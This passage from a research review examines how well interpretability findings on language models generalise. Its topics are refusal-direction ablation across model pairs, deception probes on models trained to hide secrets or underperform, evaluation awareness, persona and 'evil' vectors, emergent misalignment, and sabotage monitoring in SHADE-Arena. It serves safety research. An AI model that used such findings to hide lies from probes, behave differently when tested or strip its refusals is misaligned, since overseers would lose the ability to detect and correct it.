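| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | +45.2 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +20.2 | +5.9 |

A researcher who tested only OLMo would conclude that refusal has become much harder to remove, while one who tested only Mistral would see no change. How often each model refused before editing also matters. In the small Qwen pair, the newer model refused more than the older one by about the same margin before and after editing. The newer Mistral model refused far more than its predecessor before editing but not after, so editing removed more of its refusal.

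The Gemma result depends on where the prompts came from. On the 772 prompts from four public benchmarks, the newer model kept 6.8 points less refusal than the older one. On the other 200, which were requests for malicious code from a collection Young had compiled, it kept far more, enough to produce an overall increase of 4.7 points.

Young also measured how much the effect varies between pairs beyond what noise would explain. With dᵢ as the effect in pair i, d̄ as the average effect, v as the noise variance of one effect and k as the number of pairs,

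Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / v

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Noise alone would give a Q of about k − 1, so I² estimates the share of the variation that comes from real differences between pairs. The effects in the four larger pairs average 12.8 points, and their squared deviations from that average add up to about 847. Young's estimate of the noise, which comes mostly from repeating the same search, gives a v of about 57, so Q is about 14.9 and I² is about 80%.

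Other reasonable choices of scale and noise model reduce I² to as little as 20%, so we can't tell from these data how much the pairs really differ. The average is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5 points. The interval is wide mainly because there are only four pairs, so adding prompts would hardly narrow it.

The study doesn't isolate what changed between releases, because the paired models also differ in size and partly in architecture. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which the ease of removing refusal varied across models but did not depend on size. Safety training and architecture were the best predictors, and either could account for a difference between a chat model and a reasoning model.

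### Evidence that findings carry over

Other surveys find much more agreement between models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied 11 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's refusal direction and added it while the model processed harmless prompts. Ten of the 11 models then refused at least half of those prompts. The exception was Mistral-7B, which refused 20%, and it had refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with. This is good evidence that adding a direction causes refusal in a wide range of chat models, although the researchers chose the strength for each model aiming for that 50% target.

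They then tested whether one model's direction works in another. Since unrelated models don't share coordinates, they fitted a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same prompts. They passed the direction through the map and measured

recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals without steering) / (refusals with the model's own direction − refusals without steering)

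A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54% (95% interval 37% to 70%). Random directions recovered at most 1%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised average recovery to 102%, and recovery did not differ between models from the same family and models from different ones.

The 54% is better evidence of shared structure than the 102%. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts learns where the second model places each group, so it will turn the first model's difference in means into something close to the second model's own, even if the two models have little else in common. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered about half the effect without that information.

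The study also can't show how often a refusal direction is missing, because Armstrong and colleagues averaged only over models whose own direction worked. That is sensible for measuring transfer, but it excludes the failures that matter most for generality.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), Billa took 24 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is on, and measured how easily the answer could be read from a model's intermediate layers using its own output weights. The scores for Gemma-2-2B predicted how well steering would work in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, so the same concepts tend to be easy or hard to steer in different families. The tests used one-token completions about facts. Refusal may well vary more between families, because each developer trains it separately.

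*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) supports that caution. It studies "model organisms", which are models trained to have a particular quirk so that researchers can test whether interpretability methods detect it. How easily a quirk could be detected depended strongly on how it was trained, even when it appeared equally often in the models' behaviour. A ranking of training methods in one model family rarely held in another. Among 96 student models trained by distillation, quirks were harder to detect in those whose base model differed from the teacher's. The paper recommends testing several training methods and base models before making a general claim.

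### Why four models can be fewer than four tests

A finding can hold across several models because they share a base model, a teacher or training data. For example, if the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learn an unusually simple form of refusal from its samples, they may all have a refusal direction that is easy to find.

The later study by Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four reasoning models, three of them distilled. Two of the distilled models are the R1 students that respond alike to the same opening sentences. The third, Qwen3-8B, comes from the same developer as the base model of R1's Qwen student, so their pretraining data may overlap.

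One way to express the loss of evidence is an effective number of models. Let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between the results of models i and j, with ρᵢᵢ = 1. If all results have the same variance, the average over n models is as precise as the average over

n_eff = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

independent models. Nobody has measured these correlations for refusal, so the values below are invented.

| Pair of models | Assumed correlation |
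|---|---|
| The two students of DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 |
| R1's Qwen student and Qwen3-8B | 0.3 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 0.1 |

The six pairwise correlations add up to 1.3. Each pair appears twice in the double sum, and each model's correlation with itself adds 1, so the total is 4 + 2.6 = 6.6. The effective number is 16 / 6.6, or about 2.4. Adding another R1 student, with correlations of 0.6 with the first two models and 0.1 with the others, would leave it at 2.4. Adding an unrelated model, with correlations of 0.1 with all four, would raise it to 3.0. For a claim about reasoning models in general, one model from a new lineage therefore adds more evidence than several more students of the same teacher.

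How much evidence two models provide depends on the claim. The Llama and Qwen models distilled from R1 are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but a good pair for testing whether a refusal direction appears after R1 distillation regardless of the base model.

Counting comparisons instead of models makes the problem worse. Armstrong and colleagues studied 11 models, which form 110 ordered pairs, and each model appears in 20 of them. They therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling models. These intervals were two to three times wider than intervals calculated by treating the pairs as independent.

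The problem is likely to persist because most new open models start from existing ones. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, are increasingly built on base models from five organisations, with Qwen well ahead. A survey of 20 fine-tuned models could easily cover only three or four lineages.

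### What a narrow sample can establish

Defenders of small studies can argue that some claims need evidence from only one model. If ablating a direction ends refusal in one reasoning model, with proper controls, then a reasoning model can depend on such a direction. Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof of this kind.

The reply is correct, and it also covers a common practical case, in which a developer wants to monitor one model through its refusal direction and needs evidence only about that model. But the claim that language models refuse through a single direction is about language models in general, and an existence proof does not support it.

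Even a perfect record leaves plenty of room for exceptions. If a finding holds in all of n independent models drawn at random, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 21% for the 13 chat models in the original experiment, or 53% if they are counted as four lineages. The first figure is right only if models from the same lineage are independent, and the second only if extra models from a lineage add no information, so a fair figure lies between the two. Both also depend on random sampling, which, as Trott argues, nobody has achieved for language models.

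The surveys also provide little evidence about reasoning. Young ran every model with reasoning disabled, and Armstrong and colleagues used chat models. Neither Da Silva and colleagues nor Billa chose tasks that involve a chain of thought. The broadest refusal experiment with reasoning enabled is still the one with four models.

### What outsiders cannot test

The most capable models are usually closed, so outside researchers can reach them only through a website or a programming interface. Miller and colleagues reviewed 137 uses of closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found that researchers almost always just prompted them. The interfaces sometimes allow limited fine-tuning but give very little access to internals. Developers have commercial reasons to restrict this access, since more of it could expose their intellectual property.

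Outsiders can measure how often a closed model refuses and how much its answers vary, but they can't extract a refusal direction, ablate it or compare it with the direction in an earlier checkpoint. Developers also withdraw old versions, and outsiders then can't repeat even the behavioural tests.

Developers have also published some results. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" amplified one feature from a sparse autoencoder, which made the model bring up the bridge constantly. Da Silva and colleagues also cite a 2024 Anthropic study, *Evaluating feature steering*, which found that steering a chosen feature often had unpredictable effects and harmed general abilities. These studies show that activation steering can change a large commercial model, but they don't repeat the refusal-direction experiment, and outsiders can't rerun them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes recent calls for interpretability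 claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, a standard these studies don't meet.

Outsiders can fully examine GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from a leading developer. But it is only one model, and OpenAI may have trained its closed models differently. A developer could supply much of the missing evidence about its closed models without releasing their weights, by running a published protocol on them and reporting refusal counts before and after ablation, along with results for control directions.

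## Deception, evaluation-awareness and persona directions in reasoning models

Refusal is convenient to study because it is easy to see whether a model has refused, and lists of harmful and harmless prompts provide a ready contrast. Researchers have also reported directions for behaviours that lack one or both of these advantages, such as lying, recognising a test, taking on a character, and emergent misalignment, which is the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

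| Behaviour | What decides the label | What a direction could capture instead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer | Harm in the request |
| Deception | What the model believes | An instruction to lie, or a role |
| Evaluation awareness | Whether the model recognised a test | The prompt's format, or a written remark about testing |
| Persona | A judge's score for a trait | The wording that goes with the trait |
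| Emergent misalignment | A judge's score on unrelated questions | Anything else the fine-tuning taught |

### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025, using the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the method. The training data pairs system prompts that ask for honesty or deception with factual statements, each cut off five words before its end. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the two conditions using one layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens. Its score for a new response is the average across the response's tokens. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses.

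Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published figure, 96% of lies caught on a role-playing dataset, only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across responses, although the probe judges each response by its average token score. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. The probe hadn't changed, so the released threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. Anyone who tests a new model with the corrected threshold and compares the result with the published 96% will therefore see a drop caused by the threshold rather than the model.

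When a prompt tells the model to lie, the method transfers well to other models. Cooney and colleagues retrained the probe on 31 newer and older open models and measured balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.84, which was also the median. Scores for reasoning models ranged from 0.95 for Qwen3.5-27B to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B, with GPT-OSS-20B at 0.75.

It is less clear that these models were lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions in a fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, which would make its false statement sincere. And a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers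 therefore need a theory of the model's beliefs to count lies, which they don't need to count refusals.

Cooney and colleagues tried to meet this objection by training 13 reasoning models to hold a secret and deny it. One set of models believes the user is female. This belief appears in their chain of thought, and they use feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but they deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only conversations in which the chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

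The original method did badly on these models, with its median balanced accuracy falling from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. If it still flagged 1% of honest answers, it caught about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC was 0.75, though, so the activations still held some information and the threshold caused part of the failure. A new probe, trained on the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?", reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected conversations in which the chain of thought revealed the secret.

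Training did not cause all of the loss, since the original probe evidently fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. When a system prompt gave an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B the gender secret, the original probe still scored only 0.5, whereas the new probe scored 0.85.

### Comparing a probe with the text

If a chain of thought contains "I should deny this", a probe can succeed by detecting that sentence. To test for this, researchers train a second classifier on the text alone. It should receive all the text in the model's context up to the token where the probe takes its activation, and researchers should test both on the same held-out examples. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything beyond what is in the text.

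*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, compared probes with a text classifier that used word frequencies in the prompt. Before the chain of thought, the probes beat the classifier only modestly, so most of what they predicted was already in the prompt. After the chain, they beat it by a wide margin. This shows that the chain adds information, but not that the information is hidden, because the probes could draw on the chain and the classifier could not. A fair comparison after the chain needs a classifier that also reads the chain, preferably one stronger than word counts.

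Within one model, the text up to a token completely determines the activation at that token, so a good enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. The cleanest control therefore uses the same text with different labels, which is possible when the truth of a statement depends on which model makes it. For example, if one model has secret goal A, another has secret goal B, and both deny both goals, the denial of goal A is false from the first model and true from the second.

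| | Denies goal A | Denies goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with goal A | Lie | Honest |
| Model with goal B | Honest | Lie |

The text reveals only the column and the model's identity only the row, so neither a text-only classifier nor a probe that merely recognises the model can pick out the lies.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the two comparisons separately in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts, using six layers and all the tokens of the final exchange. When two models gave the same denial, one lying and one honest, their probe separated the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of 0.995, with the chain of thought removed. By itself, that result could reflect differences between the models. Within single models, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of eight secrets, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender secrets, and 0.63 for a model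 trained to underperform at mathematics. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, so better probes recover much of what the simpler ones missed. Testing one probe on all four cells of the table would give stronger evidence.

In the same study, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. The activations hold information about the lie, but for these models a researcher could get about as much from the output probabilities.

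The paper attributes the failure on the mathematics model to the model not really believing it has the secret goal. This explanation could excuse any failure, but the paper does test it. Adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the context raised the AUROC to 0.93. However, the example also puts evidence of the lie in the text, so the increase could reflect either the model's belief or that evidence.

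Some of their other tests are less informative about hidden beliefs. On politically sensitive questions, probes on all but the smallest model identified false answers from Chinese models with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But a language model had labelled those answers by reading them, so a text classifier with the same knowledge would do just as well.

In SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. The monitors saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. The agent had been told its hidden task, and its activations could reflect that. A monitor with the same instructions in its context would be a better control. The result is still encouraging for catching sabotage in practice, particularly because a probe takes far less compute to run. On Qwen3.5-397B, with thresholds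 that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the monitor.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually measure this recognition by having a judge search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite examples in documents from Google in 2025 and from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

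Counting how often a model says it is being tested can miss awareness that it doesn't state. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterwards, it identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Asking can itself prompt the suspicion, so these later answers don't show what the models had recognised while working.

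Probes seem to avoid this problem. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.3 70B, again a chat model, using pairs of test-like and deployment-like prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes their scoring method, which projects every prompt token onto the direction and averages the results. The measure is AUROC. The original study's main result was that the probe also worked on datasets outside its training data.

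In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained a linear probe to distinguish chain-of-thought passages that mentioned a possible test from other passages. The probe's accuracy was 95.4% in QwQ-32B, 95.1% in Qwen3-32B and 92.7% in a distilled DeepSeek model. But a judge had labelled the passages by reading them, so a text classifier could score about as well. The high accuracy therefore shows very little about awareness that a model doesn't state.

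The choice of token matters a great deal here.

| Activation from QwQ-32B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | about 71% |
| End-of-think token | about 85% |
| Last token of the marked passage | about 92% |
| Average over the marked passage | about 95% |

Only the 71% was measured before the model had written anything, and the prompt alone accounts for some of that accuracy. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote each request in a realistic version and in one with an obviously fictional web address. The fictional versions produced 57.0% of the "aware" passages and 38.7% of the others. Labeling a passage "aware" whenever the address was fictional would therefore give a balanced accuracy of (57.0 + 61.3) / 2, or 59%. A classifier given the whole prompt might reach 71%.

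They also edited the models' weights along the probe's direction. In QwQ-32B, the share of responses that mentioned testing rose from 17.7% to 57.9% when they pushed towards awareness, and fell to 0.8% when they pushed away from it. The direction therefore affects what the model writes about tests, but these counts can't show whether it changes the model's recognition of tests or only its tendency to mention them. Effects on harmful behaviour varied between models and tasks.

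Prompt format is a more serious problem for probes trained on whole datasets. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user messages. When Devbunova rewrote user messages as multiple-choice or structured problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. The error fell to 7.2% when the training data contained both formats in both classes.

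The evidence that the original probe failed is convincing, but the evidence that the repair worked is less so. Devbunova's informal "test" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and nothing about a single line of dialogue marks it as a test. The repaired probe still classified 100% of them as tests, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the dataset. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* reports that larger models rely less on format, so an 8-billion-parameter chat model may also be unusually reliant on it.

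Heidari and colleagues applied a similar method, using activations from the last prompt token, to six newer models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3 reasoning models. Their probes had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then checked whether models mentioned a test more often on prompts with more test-like activations. The highest rank correlation was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, and they interpret this as a weak link.

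That number sounds smaller than it is, because models almost never mentioned a test. If a share p of responses contain such a remark, the rank correlation with a continuous score is

ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

In Qwen3-32B, where p = 0.053, even a perfect probe would reach only about 0.39, and 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. In Nemotron, where p = 0.0017, the ceiling is 0.07. The control is a better reason for doubt, because a random direction reached 0.134 at its best layer in Qwen3-32B and did better than the probe in four of the six models.

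The comparison of training stages agrees with the refusal results in OLMo. In Olmo 3, the direction after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with the directions after preference optimisation and in the final reasoning model. Its similarity to the base model's direction was lower, at 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. Steering made the reasoning models mention tests more often, although the probe hardly predicted when they would do so unprompted.

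The strongest test so far does not take its labels from the chain of thought. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being evaluated, without mentioning the evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. This lets them test whether a probe predicts the sign before it appears. They built all their probes on the original model, so none could learn to associate the sign with evaluations.

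| Data | Best probe's AUROC before the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary conversations) | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench (varied cues of testing) | 0.512 |
| Triggers (Abdelnabi and Salem's requests) | 0.527 |

The median is 0.661, and two of the four results are no better than guessing. A direction from an Anthropic system card, which Anthropic had developed for its own models, was among those with medians of 0.45 to 0.56. More elaborate tools did little better. One that translates activations into words reached a median of 0.717, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632.

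The text-only control seriously undermines the probe's BBH result. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that one word predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973, well above the probe's 0.850.

The awareness may still be present in the activations despite these results. Donnelly and colleagues moved probes from one set of weights to another, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents a test. The sign may also mean something narrower than awareness. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench, which are also a test. Still, telling the model that it was not being tested cut the sign to below 1% on all the data the researchers tried, so it isn't simply a response to multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on the sign itself would show whether the activations contain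 the information.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 using two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of a trait. The model answers questions under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of responses, averaged over the response tokens. A judge scores how strongly a response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Their main quantitative result was a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait.

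In a reasoning model, "response tokens" may or may not include the chain of thought. If the chain has 2,000 tokens and the answer 200, the chain makes up 91% of an average over both. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) computed its vectors from only the tokens after the chain in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, then added them while the model was reasoning. In the paper's printed example, a vector for an "arbiter" character made the model stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution. A direction computed from the answer can evidently influence the chain, though one example isn't enough to tell how reliably.

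Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the broadest test in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, covering 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They added each trait's vector at increasing strengths and compared the judge's scores.

| Result | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Low score at first, and steering raised it | 28 traits | 18 traits |
| High score at first, and steering changed little | 24 traits | 29 traits |
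| Steering had little effect, or there was no usable vector | 1 trait | 6 traits |

The method therefore carries over for many traits, but the middle row provides little evidence about the vectors. A trait that already scores 90 can rise by only 10 points, however good its vector is. Subtracting the vector would have tested these traits properly, but Zeng and colleagues only added it. GPT-OSS-20B also judged both models, although in a check on three traits its scores followed the same trends as another judge's.

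Extracting a direction for the trait "evil" failed in GPT-OSS-20B because the model refused to write the evil responses needed for the contrast set. Zeng and colleagues then took a vector from a fine-tuned variant, and it brought out the trait in the original model. The remaining refusals appeared in the chain of thought. Someone who stopped at the empty contrast set could have concluded that GPT-OSS-20B has no such direction.

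### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The natural representation-level claim is that one direction carries this change. An early test in chat models supported this claim, as ablating the direction cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

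Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had the chat model Qwen2.5-14B process identical responses twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful, and averaged the activation differences over the response tokens. The response text is the same in both runs, so it can't explain a difference between them. However, the system prompts still differ, and attention can carry information about their wording into the response-token activations.

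This gave a small set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the directions may be needed for that learning in general, not only for its spread to other topics. Editing the weights after fine-tuning did not work.

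*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) supports the addition result by another method. The added vector was a fine-tuned model's activations minus a base model's, and it caused misbehaviour across unrelated tasks.

No one seems to have published a test of such a direction in a reasoning model, although *Thought Crime* (2025) reported that the behaviour itself occurs in these models. As with refusal, a replication would need to judge the chain of thought and the answer separately.

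### Which refusal lessons carry over

Token position matters even more for these findings than for refusal, because a model may already have written the label the probe is meant to predict by late in its chain of thought. Any probe that uses tokens after the start of thinking therefore needs a text-only control. Probes on earlier tokens need one too, as the first word of each BBH prompt shows.

Here too, a replication can fail because the method was badly adapted rather than because the mechanism is missing. The original deception probe failed on trained lies that a larger probe could often detect, and Zeng and colleagues found a vector for "evil" only when they looked outside the standard procedure. The advice to vary the prompts also applies, and both classes should come from the same datasets in the same format.

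The experiments that keep, remove or replace the chain of thought would also be useful for studying evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues cite conflicting results from adding or deleting remarks about being tested. One study found that this changed how often models acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Steering a model towards evaluation awareness while keeping its original chain of thought would show whether the direction has any effect apart from changing those remarks.

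These studies mostly avoid the problem with scoring the first generated token, because they judge complete responses or train probes on labelled examples. The central refusal test is harder to transfer. Ablating a refusal direction works if the model stops refusing, but a model whose "deception direction" has been ablated might become honest, lose track of what it believes, or lie in a way the probe no longer detects. A deception probe can also be useful as a monitor without controlling behaviour. It should be tested on lies unlike those in its training data, to measure how many it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms and how many of those a reader of the text would have missed.
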